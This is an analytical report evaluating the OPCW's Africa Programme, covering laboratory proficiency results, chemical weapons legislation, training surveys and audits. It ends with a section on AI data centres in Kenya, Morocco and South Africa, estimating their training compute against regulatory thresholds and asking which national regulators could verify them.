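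The 2025 test was unusually hard. Only two of the 17 regular participants earned an A, compared with 16 of 27 in the test that had secured Algeria's designation. Designated laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania all received C's, and each identified fewer chemicals than the Algerians did. All four are still on the list, and they are probably the four that the OPCW describes as temporarily suspended, since no other listed laboratory has a recent C or D. The OPCW seems to have treated Algeria more severely, presumably because of the false positive.

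The institute cannot have regained its designation since then, because it needs three new ratings to replace the F and only one test should have finished between March and December 2026. If it took that test and does well in the next two, it could return to the list around August 2027.

The sixth-phase target was for a laboratory to *gain* designation, so Algeria still counts towards it. A target of holding designation at the end of the phase would have been better for a programme that wanted lasting results.

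The institute has continued to teach. In February 2025 it helped train 25 specialists from 21 African countries to take samples from heavily contaminated places. The OPCW planned another such course in Algiers for April 2026, two weeks after it published the list without Algeria. Other countries can still learn from the institute because its chemists kept their skills when it lost its designation.

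### Nigeria, Morocco, South Africa and Kenya

Algeria is the only African country to have met the full standard since 2006. The other African laboratories in recent tests have had mixed results, though one in Nigeria has improved markedly. The last column of the table comes from the OPCW's evaluation (2026). The table omits the test that ended in August 2024.

| Laboratory | March 2024 | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
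|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie institute | A (6 of 6) | B (7 of 8) | F (6 of 7) | – |
| Nigeria, NAFDAC | D (0 of 6) | D (1 of 8) | C (5 of 7) | B (6 of 7) |
| South Africa, Protechnik | B (5 of 6) | C (5 of 8) | Withdrew | B (6 of 7) |
| Morocco, police laboratory | D (1 of 6) | – | – | Unrated (7 of 7) |
| Morocco, gendarmerie laboratory | – | – | C (4 of 7) | C (5 of 7) |
| Kenya, Government Chemists Department | – | – | – | Unrated (3 of 7) |
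| Tanzania, Government Chemist | – | – | – | Unrated (0 of 7) |

The unrated laboratories were trial participants, who receive detailed results but no rating that could count towards designation.

NAFDAC, Nigeria's food and drug regulator, reported all six chemicals in the test that ended in March 2024, but scored nothing only because it lacked enough data to prove any of them. A year later it reported six of the eight chemicals and could prove one. Its analysts and instruments were evidently finding most of the chemicals, but the laboratory provided too little evidence for them, because of either how it analysed the samples or how it wrote up the results.

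Training can help with this sort of problem. A British-funded project had been helping NAFDAC and Kenya's Government Chemists Department since at least 2019, with visits, practice tests and online advice. In February 2025, two chemists from each laboratory attended a course at VERIFIN in Helsinki. In March they trained at the OPCW's centre for the proficiency tests, and the project's sixth phase ended on 31 March. NAFDAC started its next official test in April and proved the presence of five of the seven chemicals, in the same hard test in which Algeria received its F. It proved the presence of six in the following test.

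The timing suggests that the training probably helped, but NAFDAC may also have obtained new instruments or reference chemicals. The OPCW also requires any laboratory that makes an error to explain the cause and the remedy before it can enter another test, so laboratories learn from failed attempts too. The improvement took time. NAFDAC had attended a similar course in Helsinki in February 2023 and received an evaluation visit that March, but it still scored nothing a year later.

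Morocco's National Laboratory of Scientific and Technical Police had the same weakness. In the test that ended in March 2024, it reported all six chemicals but could prove only one. In November 2024 it began twinning with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, and OPCW staff advised it on how to gain designation. In its trial a year later it proved all seven chemicals. A rated test might have gone less well, but the improvement is still impressive. Morocco's gendarmerie laboratory, which also asked the OPCW for advice, has received two C's.

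Protechnik, in South Africa, has more experience than most of the other laboratories and hosts OPCW courses for African chemists. Its June 2024 course had 20 participants from 13 countries. Its twinning with TNO, a Dutch research organisation, stopped during the pandemic and had resumed by 2023. Since then, Protechnik has earned two B's and a C in OPCW tests and withdrawn from another test before the samples arrived. The OPCW does not explain the withdrawal.

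Protechnik seems to struggle with consistency. In March 2026 it lost its A because its data on one chemical were insufficient. NAFDAC and designated laboratories in India and Romania also lost an A over that chemical, so it was probably just a difficult one.

Kenya's Government Chemists Department has had much the same British-funded help as NAFDAC but did worse in its trial, reporting four of the seven chemicals and proving three. It had trouble both finding chemicals and proving them, so better report-writing alone would not be enough. The OPCW wrote in 2025 that the assisted laboratories were making "steady progress". That is a fair description of NAFDAC, but one trial result is not enough to judge Kenya's progress.

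Tanzania's Government Chemist is roughly where NAFDAC was in 2024. It reported six chemicals and proved none.

If NAFDAC or Protechnik earned an A in each of the two tests after March 2026, it could qualify in about March 2027. The two Moroccan laboratories and Kenya's need three good ratings, so they could qualify in about August 2027 at the earliest. All of them would also need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers chemical warfare agents, and it is unclear which have it. A laboratory's existing accreditation may cover only food or drug testing.

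### Instruments, spare parts and reference chemicals

The test results show where a laboratory fell short but not always why. "Insufficient data" could mean a chemist left out a spectrum. It could also mean the laboratory lacked a second instrument to confirm the first result, or a pure reference sample for comparison. Such samples can be hard to buy when a laboratory does not know in advance which of thousands of related chemicals it will need. The OPCW's reference database helps but does not replace every sample.

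The Secretariat's Equipment Exchange Programme arranges donations from laboratories in other countries. In March 2023 Germany sent a set of equipment to Tanzania, and in July it sent two devices with spare parts to Kenya. Another German donation went to Tanzania's Mwenge University in early 2024. That August the donor, a private company, trained ten of the university's staff to use the equipment, according to the OPCW. These three transfers met the sixth phase's target.

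The spare parts and training matter as much as the devices. The main instrument for this work, a mass spectrometer, needs clean gas, reliable electricity and regular servicing, and a broken pump can put it out of use for months if the nearest engineer is abroad. Donated equipment also helps only the institution that receives it, so the devices at Mwenge University will not improve the Government Chemist's test results unless the two institutions share them.

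African states had asked for help with maintenance, and in December 2024 the Secretariat held its first course on the subject in Wrocław, Poland, with money from Germany and the European Union. Seven people, one each from Algeria, Botswana, Ghana, Libya, Malawi, Namibia and Tanzania, spent five days learning to prevent faults and make basic repairs. The OPCW had planned to train 30 people from at least ten laboratories by the end of 2025.

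Five days is too short to train a chemist as a service engineer, but a chemist who can clean an ion source or replace a filter may save a laboratory weeks of waiting. This kind of course is probably more useful to most African laboratories than training for the proficiency tests, since few will ever seek designation. The sixth phase also aimed for 20 African states to have laboratories that could reliably identify chemicals covered by the Convention. Africans took at least 95 places on the OPCW's laboratory courses in the year to May 2025, but there appears to be no published count of how many states reached that standard.

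### Training or a well-funded institution?

Algeria's designation mostly shows what a well-funded institution can do with modest help. The institute had chosen its goal, bought its instruments and passed an OPCW assessment before the twinning began. The help was still useful, and the institute credits the Finnish fellowships and the German specialists with improving its skills. Because the standard is two A's and a B, a small improvement can decide the result. But there is little reason to think the same fellowships and visits would have brought designation to a laboratory without such funding.

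Nigeria and Morocco are better evidence that training works. Both laboratories could already detect most of the chemicals, and both became much better at proving what they had detected after intensive, individual help. Kenya's laboratory had similar help to Nigeria's but is still well behind, which suggests that a laboratory's starting point matters a lot. The differences could be in instruments, staff or management, and the OPCW would do well to publish which of these it found on its evaluation visits.

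The cheapest way for donors to help a second African laboratory gain designation is probably to keep supporting NAFDAC, Protechnik and Morocco's police laboratory. Kenya may first need better equipment and more practice with basic analysis.

To keep a designation, a government has to keep paying for working instruments, a valid accreditation and a team that can drop its other work for 15 days at least once a year. Algeria had all of this in 2024. Its German partners were still helping it in 2025, when one wrong chemical was enough to undo the result.

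## Comparing the four areas: what changed and what the numbers can show

The sixth phase (2023 to 2025) is the easiest to judge because it was the first with numerical targets for lasting results in most areas. The table lists activities from June 2024 to May 2025.

| Area | Target for lasting results | Activity in one year | Reported result | Evidence that the programme caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
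| Laws | 28 states with comprehensive laws | Three drafts reviewed, two review forums, one conference | 25 states in July 2025, up from 23 | Weak: no published account links the two new laws to the OPCW's help |
| National authority staff | 15 states supporting one another | One online course on declarations, three large meetings, Kenya's pairing with India | Ten states declared activities for 2024 | Weak: Kenya was already filing on time |
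| Customs | 15 states enforcing the transfers regime, eight training their own officers, 15 with supporting laboratories | Two workshops, two courses for laboratories | No count published | None published |
| Laboratories | Three with better test results, one of them designated | 13 courses, visits and meetings | Algeria designated in 2024 but off the list by March 2026; better results in Nigeria and Morocco | Fairly good for Nigeria and Morocco, weaker for Algeria |

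The OPCW planned to train national authority staff from ten states in declarations and inspections, but it set no target for how many states would then file declarations. This would have been one of the easiest results to measure, because the OPCW already publishes lists of which states have filed. "Supporting one another" is much harder to measure, since two delegates swapping advice at a regional meeting might count.

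The laboratories did best against their targets. The laboratories of Algeria's gendarmerie, Nigeria's food and drug regulator and Morocco's police all arguably improved, although the Moroccan result came from a test that ended three months after the phase.

### Why one laboratory succeeded while laws lagged

The difference is partly explained by the laboratory target being easier. It required only one designation, which the strongest candidate on the continent could achieve alone. The legislation target required five states to adopt comprehensive laws, and the 29 that still lacked them in January 2023 had not adopted them in the programme's first 15 years. If the laboratory target had also been five, the programme would have missed it by a wide margin.

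The Algerian institute also controlled most of what it needed. With the defence ministry's support, it could buy instruments, assign chemists and decide when to enter a test. The national accreditation body and the OPCW had to approve its work, but they did so on technical grounds. By contrast, a draft law typically needs approval from the justice ministry, the cabinet, parliament and the head of state, all of which have other matters to deal with.

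A bill can fail to pass within a phase even if nobody opposes it. Suppose it needs action from five bodies, each with an 80% chance of acting within three years. If the chances are independent, all five act in time only 33% of the time, while a project that needs one body succeeds 80% of the time. These figures are invented, and in practice a determined minister can bring the other bodies along.

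A government can tell fairly easily whether its draft law covers the seven provisions that make up the initial measures, so having a clear standard explains only part of the difference between laboratories and legislation. Laboratories also have the advantage of getting a result every time they enter a test, which shows them which chemicals they missed. A bill may get one detailed review from the Secretariat and then wait for years with nothing to prompt the next step.

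Clarity matters more for customs, because nobody has defined what a state must do to count as enforcing the transfers regime. The customs service also depends on the national authority, a laboratory and sometimes a law that does not exist yet. Enforcement therefore requires several institutions to cooperate, as passing a law does, but no single event marks its completion.

Laws have the advantage of tending to last. The two new laws are presumably still in force, while Algeria's designation lasted less than two years, so legislation may have produced the more durable result even though it did worse against its target.

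### Where the activities went

Some 850 Africans attended 58 activities from June 2024 to May 2025, but the OPCW organised only 26 of these specifically for Africa. Most of the others were courses for all regions. The annex that describes the activities also includes a course for Asian states in Kuala Lumpur, because an instructor from Namibia helped to teach it.

The OPCW also counted 67 events and support activities and some 750 participants in the calendar year 2024. Both periods include June to December 2024, so adding the totals would count many activities twice. The 2024 figure also seems to include more kinds of support, so the lower number for the later period does not show a decline.

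The table below sorts the annex's entries by objective. The attendance figures are minimums because the annex gives only the number of African countries for some courses, and for those the table counts one person per country.

| Objective | Activities | Share of activities | African attendance (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National implementation, including laws and declarations | 7 | 13% | 164 |
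| Control of transfers | 4 | 7% | 65 |
| Emergency response | 22 | 39% | 309 |
| Chemical safety and security | 8 | 14% | 81 |
| Laboratories | 13 | 23% | 104 |
| Peaceful chemistry | 2 | 4% | 92 |
| Total | 56 | 100% | 815 |

The total is slightly below 58, partly because one entry covers two parallel courses. The table leaves out the seventh objective, which consists of committee meetings, publicity and work with partners.

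Emergency response and peaceful chemistry together account for 24 of the 56 activities, or 43%. Laws, declarations and transfers account for 11, or 20%. Only three of those 11 dealt mainly with laws: the conference in Windhoek and the forums with Namibia and with São Tomé and Príncipe. Another of the 11 was a course on declarations.

The imbalance depends somewhat on how one counts activities. The annex lists each part of an emergency-training cycle separately. If each cycle counts once, emergency response falls from 22 activities to 14, or 29% of the new total. The table also leaves out grants for peaceful chemistry, which supported four conferences, two fellowships and five research projects. If each of these counts as an activity, and the parts of each cycle still count separately, emergency response and peaceful chemistry together make up about half of the total, and laws, declarations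 and transfers about a sixth.

The number of activities is also a poor guide to effort or value. A one-day online forum with five officials from São Tomé and Príncipe counts the same as the Associate Programme, a course in industrial chemistry that lasts about two months, yet the forum could easily matter more to the treaty. The Secretariat cannot hold many such forums, because each needs a government that has a draft law and wants to discuss it. So the figures do not prove that the Secretariat neglects laws, but they show that most of the programme's activity would continue much as before even if no African parliament passed another law.

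### Places filled and people trained

The attendance figures in the table add up to nearly the 850 participants the OPCW reports. This suggests that the OPCW counts places filled, so someone who attends three courses counts three times.

The cycle for police and other investigators from French-speaking countries, for example, recorded 64 attendances across its four parts (18, 18, 14 and 14). If the same people continued from one part to the next, as the design intends, the Secretariat trained only about 18 investigators. That is probably better than giving 64 people one course each, but it reaches far fewer people.

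Repeat attendance is less useful when the same official attends similar seminars every year. The Secretariat seems aware of this, as the OPCW excluded people who had attended similar events in the previous three years from a chemical safety seminar in Seychelles in October 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

Attendance should be the easiest thing to count, but even these figures can differ slightly between documents. The OPCW reported 28 participants from ten African states at a workshop on illicit transfers near The Hague in May 2025. Its later report on counter-terrorism gives 25 participants from nine states for what appears to be the same workshop.

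### What the OPCW asks its trainees

The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) describes how the Secretariat evaluates its cooperation programmes. These programmes include work on chemical safety, laboratories and peaceful chemistry in all regions, but not emergency training or help with laws.

After most courses, participants fill in a questionnaire. They rate six things, from the quality of the presentations to the knowledge they gained, on a scale from "nil" to "excellent". The OPCW publishes the answers as percentages for each course, without the number of people who replied. The laboratory maintenance course in Wrocław had seven participants, so one person's answer could change a rating by 14 percentage points.

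Some programmes have stronger checks. Courses in chemical analysis include theoretical and practical tests, which show whether participants can do the work at the end of the course. In the Associate Programme, participants and their lecturers and industry supervisors assess each other. For fellowships, the host institution reports on the fellow.

The Secretariat also follows some participants' careers and notes, for example, that a number of former Associates now work for the OPCW. This is good for them, and perhaps for the OPCW, but their home countries may each have lost a trained chemist.

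Each year the Secretariat also looks at the longer-term impact of one programme. In 2025 it chose the Chemical Safety and Security Management Programme and sent an online survey to national authorities and everyone who had taken part from 2022 to 2024. The published results do not include the number of replies or the response rate.

| Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Overall experience | Excellent 76%, good 18%, needs improvement 6% |
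| Participants | Did your understanding improve? | Very significantly 48%, significantly 42%, moderately 7% |
| Participants | Was the content relevant to your job? | Very significantly 61%, significantly 34%, moderately 4% |
| Participants | Have you shared what you learned? | Yes 96%, no 4% |
| National authorities | Overall assessment | Excellent 45%, good 50%, needs improvement 5% |
| National authorities | Do you give specific support to get more from the programme? | Yes 75%, no 14%, not sure 11% |
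| National authorities | Has it had a positive impact on national capabilities or implementation? | Yes 86%, no 2%, not sure 11% |
| National authorities | Is any follow-up under way or planned? | Yes 68%, no 23%, not sure 9% |

Perhaps 44 national authorities replied, or 23% of the OPCW's 193 members. That is the smallest number that would produce all of the percentages. Larger numbers, such as 88, would also fit, but 44 is plausible because only 50 states contributed to the Secretariat's 2024 survey of chemical safety needs.

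High ratings are to be expected from people who chose to attend a course and answer a survey about it. They may well have learned a lot, but none of the published questions was about a specific change, such as a new regulation or a safety inspection that would not otherwise have happened. The question about positive impact covers both "national capabilities" and implementation of the Convention, so an official could answer yes because one colleague had become better informed.

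The answers about follow-up are more informative. A quarter of the national authorities that replied gave no specific support or were not sure whether they did, and about a third had no follow-up planned or did not know of any. The Africa Programme relies on national authorities for both support and follow-up. If the offices that did not reply are less active, as seems likely, both shares are higher among all national authorities.

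About a third of the participants were African, but the OPCW does not report their answers separately. The survey therefore does not show whether the Africa Programme reached its target of 15 states with better chemical safety practices. The survey was more useful for designing courses. About improvements, 36% of the suggestions were for more practical work and field visits, and another 35% were for more online training and courses for particular regions or languages.

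### Audits and the assessment due at the end of 2026

The OPCW's internal oversight office could examine the programme more independently than the staff who run it. According to the OPCW's *Office of Internal Oversight*, the office audits the organisation's controls and finances, manages its evaluations and checks whether its programmes are effective.

In 2019 and 2022 the office had other assignments. The OPCW lists six for 2019, including official travel, staff recruitment and software licences, and six for 2022, including credit cards and the recruitment of inspectors. One of the 2022 assignments, an evaluation of gender and diversity, covered the division that runs the Africa Programme, but it was not about whether the courses worked. The office may have looked at the programme in another year, but we found no sign that it did.

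An audit would not guarantee improvements. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2020 the Secretariat had carried out 63% of the office's recommendations from the previous five years.

The Secretariat's own assessment of the sixth phase is due one year after the phase ended, around the end of December 2026. No results had appeared by early December, consistent with that schedule. Waiting a year makes sense because a customs academy needs time to change its curriculum and a parliament needs time to debate a bill. By contrast, the OPCW says it reported on the assessment of the entire second phase in August 2013, four months before that phase ended.

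The seventh phase began in January 2026, so the assessment came too late to influence its design, though it can still lead to changes during the phase. The Secretariat plans to carry out the assessment with the African national authorities. They know most about what happened in their countries, but they would partly be judging their own follow-up work. A few checks that do not depend on these authorities would make the results more convincing.

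Outside researchers could do some of this. Mapako has proposed that member states set up a fund for civil society groups. A rotating committee of states, rather than the Secretariat, would choose the recipients. The fund is meant to increase these groups' role in the OPCW's work, but it could also pay African researchers to check the programme's results.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a perfect count of results would not show what the programme caused, because the states that ask for help are often the ones that already want to act. A government that sends in a draft law for review has at least one official working on it, and might have passed the law without the Secretariat's comments. Similarly, Algeria's institute had been working towards designation since 2014.

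Other organisations work on the same problems in the same countries. In December 2024 the Stimson Center, an American research institute, held an online discussion about Botswana's chemical sector, and the Secretariat took part. The European Union and the United Nations also have projects on chemical threats in Africa. If Botswana tightened its controls next year, several organisations could reasonably claim some of the credit.

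The usual solution is to compare countries that received help with similar ones that did not. Other regions offer a very rough comparison. African states have passed comprehensive laws at about the same pace as the rest since 2007, so there is no sign that the programme made them legislate faster. But the OPCW also helped states in other regions, and Africa might have fallen further behind without the programme. The comparison makes a large effect on laws unlikely, but a small one would be hard to see.

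The Secretariat could get somewhat better evidence at little cost. It planned legislative review forums for only six African states in the sixth phase, so some states had to wait. If more states with finished drafts ask for a forum than it can serve, it could choose the order by lot, then compare the states that went first with those still waiting after two or three years. With about six states in each group, only a very large difference would be convincing, but results from several phases could be combined. Customs academies might suit this method better, because an academy can change its curriculum without a parliamentary vote.

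The progress of the Nigerian and Moroccan laboratories is more persuasive evidence, even without a comparison group, because the OPCW tested both on unknown samples before and after they received help. Other factors may also have contributed to their progress.

The Secretariat can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that states are responsible for laws and follow-up. The sixth-phase plan describes the programme as a "joint venture" in which national authorities are expected to turn what their people learn into lasting results. The Secretariat should therefore not be blamed for every missing law or given all the credit for Algeria's designation.

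This answer explains why the programme might miss a target, but not why most of the targets have no published count. The Secretariat chose the targets, so it presumably had some idea of how to recognise a state that had met them. It could publish a list of the states it thinks qualify, with a sentence of evidence for each. Governments would probably object to some entries, and their objections would also be useful.

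## AI data centres in Kenya, Morocco and South Africa, and who could check them

Africa has few of the machines that an AI agreement would cover. Developers train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, running together for weeks. The continent has 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages*. Much of that capacity presumably serves websites and business software rather than AI.

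Kenya, Morocco and South Africa all have large AI projects, though most have not been built. All three have also worked with the OPCW. Kenya's national authority trained with India's, and Morocco and South Africa have laboratories that could qualify for OPCW designation. *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) also describes a $1 billion data-centre project in Egypt, but Egypt has not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and has no such record with the OPCW.

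| Project | Owner and partners | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, South Africa | Cassava Technologies | More than 2,000 GPUs | Running and full |
| Johannesburg, South Africa | Cassava Technologies | 20 MW | Proposed |
| Stratos cloud, South Africa | Stratos Lab, Ecoblox, Digital Parks Africa | Over 400 GPUs | Announced, no start date |
| Nexus, near Casablanca, Morocco | Nexus Core Systems, Naver Cloud, Nvidia | 500 MW eventually | Early design |
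| Dakhla, Western Sahara | Unclear | Unclear | Approved by Morocco |
| Sovereign data centre, Morocco | Digital ministry, with Vertiv | 50 MW | Memorandum signed |
| Olkaria, Kenya | Microsoft and G42 | 100 MW, later 1 GW | Stalled |
| Tatu City, Kenya | Airtel's subsidiary Nxtra | 44 MW | Under construction |
| Mombasa, Kenya | Amaco Energy Group | $1.5 billion | Proposed |

### South Africa: a running site with customers elsewhere

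Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, began operating its Cape Town site in 2026. The head of its data-centre business says the site has more than 2,000 GPUs (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). An earlier trade-press article, Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $700m AI data centre rollout*, put the first delivery at 3,000.

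An outsider can roughly check these numbers. TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, placed the Cape Town system 36th in the world in June 2026 and listed it as having 285,696 "cores". This count includes both ordinary processor cores and the small processing units inside GPUs (The Next Platform, 2025). Each Nvidia H200 GPU has 132 of these units, so a server with eight H200s and two 48-core processors has 8 × 132 + 2 × 48 = 1,152 cores. Dividing 285,696 by 1,152 gives exactly 248 servers, or 1,984 GPUs. That agrees well with "more than 2,000" if Cassava left a few servers out of the test, and less well with 3,000.

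The check works only because Cassava chose to enter the ranking. Many operators of large machines never do.

Google and Nvidia, the American company that makes the chips, are shareholders in Cassava, according to ITWeb. Cassava is in talks with investors in the United States and the Middle East, seeking up to $1 billion, mostly for more GPUs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Popa. It wants 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030, but its South African chief executive told Bannier that the final number would depend on demand. The Johannesburg site is part of this expansion.

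Cassava's intended customers are university researchers, start-ups and governments. It has also promised computing time to charities that the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) supports in eight other African countries, and it can sell spare capacity to users of Nvidia's cloud anywhere in the world, according to TechCentral (2025). South African officials who visited the building would therefore need Cassava's customer records to find out who was using the machines.

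The second South African project is smaller but will use newer chips. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports that three companies will install more than 50 servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. The companies have not said when the service will start or which building will house the servers (tech.africa, *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud*). Microsoft plans to spend $329 million on its existing South African data centres and on land, power and water for new ones.

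### Morocco: large plans, small first steps

A group led by the South Korean company Naver Cloud, Nvidia and the operator Nexus Core Systems plans the largest of the Moroccan sites, at Nouaceur, on the edge of Casablanca. Berthier (2026), in *Le Maroc, futur leader continental africain des data centers et de l'IA*, writes that it will cost $1.2 billion and eventually reach 500 MW, more than the capacity now installed in Africa's five leading data-centre countries combined. That comparison conflicts with figures from the Singapore university NTU (2025), which add up to 810 MW for South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco.

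The $1.2 billion budget looks far too small for 500 MW. Cassava's $700 million programme was meant to cover 15,000 GPUs, or about $47,000 each including the buildings. At that price, $1.2 billion would cover about 26,000 GPUs, which need roughly 65 MW. The money is probably for a first stage, and *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) calls it an initial budget.

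The first stage may be smaller still. In October 2026 the British firm FiveNines began early design of a 20 MW AI data centre near Casablanca, according to *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca* (Daoudi, 2026). Within days, The North Africa Post's *UK Group Joins $1.2 Bln Nexus AI Factory in Morocco* reported that the same firm had joined the Nexus project. If the two reports describe the same site, the current design covers only 20 MW of the project's planned 500 MW.

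Badel's *Nvidia zet zwaar in op Marokko met twee AI-projecten* reports that Nvidia described two Moroccan projects in its own publication on 21 September 2026. One of them, Cassava's, is still a plan. Nvidia sells the chips for both, so its confirmation shows commercial interest but not that either project is fully funded.

Two other projects have government backing. In July 2026 the digital ministry signed a memorandum with Vertiv, an American maker of data-centre equipment, for a 50 MW "sovereign" data centre, according to *Le Maroc s'allie à Vertiv pour un data center souverain* (Kerboute, 2026). In April, several Moroccan public institutions approved a data centre in Dakhla that would run only on renewable energy.

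Unlike the others, Dakhla is in Western Sahara, which Morocco controls and claims but the United Nations lists as a non-self-governing territory. Other states might disagree about whether Morocco could act as the host state there under an AI agreement, and an inspection could look like taking a side.

### Kenya: a dispute over power and payment

President William Ruto announced the Olkaria project in Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, would build a geothermal-powered data centre and sell cloud services across East Africa. Two years later, Ruto said the data centre would need a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 MW of generating capacity, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

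That is true only of the full project. According to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), an official at the government's investment agency said the companies planned to start with 100 MW and grow to 1 GW. He put Kenya's peak demand at about 2,400 MW, so the country nominally had enough spare capacity for the first stage.

The companies also wanted the government to pay for a certain amount of capacity every year. The talks broke down when it could not promise as much as Microsoft asked, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). This seems a better explanation than power for why even the first stage did not begin. Kenya's technology envoy has denied that the project is dead, but *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project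 in September 2026.

The payment guarantee would also have mattered for verification. A government that has promised to buy a site's capacity loses money if it orders the site to stop work, so it may be reluctant to inspect the site.

Airtel's data centre in Tatu City, near Nairobi, is the most advanced of the Kenyan projects. It should open in July 2027, a few months later than planned, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*. Airtel says it will support AI, but the number and type of chips are unclear. The Greek company Amaco wants to build another in Mombasa that would make its own electricity from liquefied natural gas. That plan still needs approval, according to Wanzala's *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*.

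### How much training these sites could do

Most rules on advanced AI measure a model by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train it. For a data centre, the estimate is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H200 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 3,000 H200s would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). The 2,000 chips that Cassava has confirmed in Cape Town would perform about 6 × 10^24 in the same time.

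For planned sites, we can estimate the number of chips from the power supply. Cassava expects 40,000 GPUs to need just over 100 MW, or about 2.5 kW each including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Johannesburg's 20 MW could run about 8,000 GPUs, and the full Nexus site could run about 200,000. The next table shows how long each site would need to reach three thresholds if it used every chip for one model.

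| Threshold (operations) | Cape Town, 2,000 GPUs | Johannesburg, 8,000 GPUs | Nexus, 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 14 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| 10^25 | 145 days | 36 days | 35 hours |
| 10^26 | 4 years | 1 year | 14 days |

The lowest threshold comes from a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above that threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

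So the Cape Town data centre could train a model that crosses the European threshold in about five months, but it is far too slow to train one covered by the Californian law. Both laws place duties on the company that develops the model, not on the data centre or its host state. If a French company trained a model above the European threshold in Cape Town for sale in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission, but neither law would require anyone to tell the South African government.

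Rules aimed at sites vary even more. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report computing clusters that could do 10^20 operations per second. The Cape Town cluster has about 2% of that capacity. The draft treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H200s. That would include the Cape Town cluster, the Stratos project and perhaps some university machines. A host state's workload would depend heavily on which kind of threshold an agreement adopted.

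These are upper limits. The Cape Town site serves many customers, and one customer is unlikely to get all of it for five months. Much of the work is probably inference (running finished models), which does not count towards a training threshold.

Counting chips can also mislead, so an inspector would need to know the model of each chip as well as the number. The partners in the Stratos project advertise 7.2 exaflops (7.2 × 10^18 operations per second) without giving the precision of the calculations. Divided among 50 servers, the total matches Nvidia's per-server figure for very low-precision work. At the precision assumed for Cape Town, the speed would be about an eighth as high, but 400 B300s could still do almost half as much training as Cape Town's 2,000 H200s.

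High prices make it somewhat less likely, for now, that a developer would try to hide a large training run in Africa. Renting an H100 there cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, 85% more than the world average, according to the price tracker Signwl, as quoted by allAfrica. The developer would also have to occupy most of one of the continent's few big sites, where other customers would notice the missing capacity.

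### Which public bodies could look inside

Each state already has regulators that deal with some part of a data centre.

| Area | Kenya | Morocco | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Energy and Petroleum Regulatory Authority | ANRE | National Energy Regulator |
| Telecoms | Communications Authority | ANRT | Independent Communications Authority |
| Personal data | Data Protection Commissioner | CNDP | Information Regulator |
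| Investment | Kenya Investment Authority | AMDIE | InvestSA |
| Customs | Kenya Revenue Authority | Customs administration | South African Revenue Service |

None of them appears to have an explicit power to inspect what an AI chip is computing. The data protection offices come closest, since Kenya's commissioner and South Africa's regulator can search premises with a court warrant, and Morocco's commission can also investigate. But their authority covers personal data, so they could ask, for instance, whether a company had trained a model on Kenyan medical records, but probably not how many operations the training took.

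Kenya has shown that it will act against a foreign technology company. In 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, and police searched its Nairobi warehouse and removed equipment. But Worldcoin collected data from people in the street, and an AI training run inside a locked building would produce few complaints that could start an investigation.

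Cybersecurity agencies have some access too. Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law and Morocco's 2020 cybersecurity law both provide for audits of computer systems that the state considers critical. A large AI site might count as critical, but auditors would check whether its systems are safe from attackers, not what the owner does with them.

Electricity records could be useful for verification, although that is not their purpose. A site that draws 20 MW day and night is hard to hide from its electricity supplier, and a sudden rise in demand could show that the owner has added chips. The records would not reliably distinguish training from inference. A site that generates its own power, as Amaco proposes in Mombasa, would not appear in the grid's records, although its gas deliveries would pass through customs.

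Customs officers would also see the servers arrive, but they would have the same trouble with tariff codes as they do with chemicals. AI servers normally enter under heading 8471 of the Harmonized System, which also covers laptops and office computers. The declared value would help officers tell them apart, since a server with eight advanced GPUs costs several hundred thousand dollars.

South Africa's Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction may also be relevant. It controls trade in goods with both civilian and military uses and serves as the national authority for the Convention. South Africa is the only African member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate such controls, and the group's lists include some high-performance computers. The council therefore has experience with both inspections and controlled technology, but its present powers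 cover weapons and trade, not the everyday use of a data centre.

### AI strategies in the three states and the African Union

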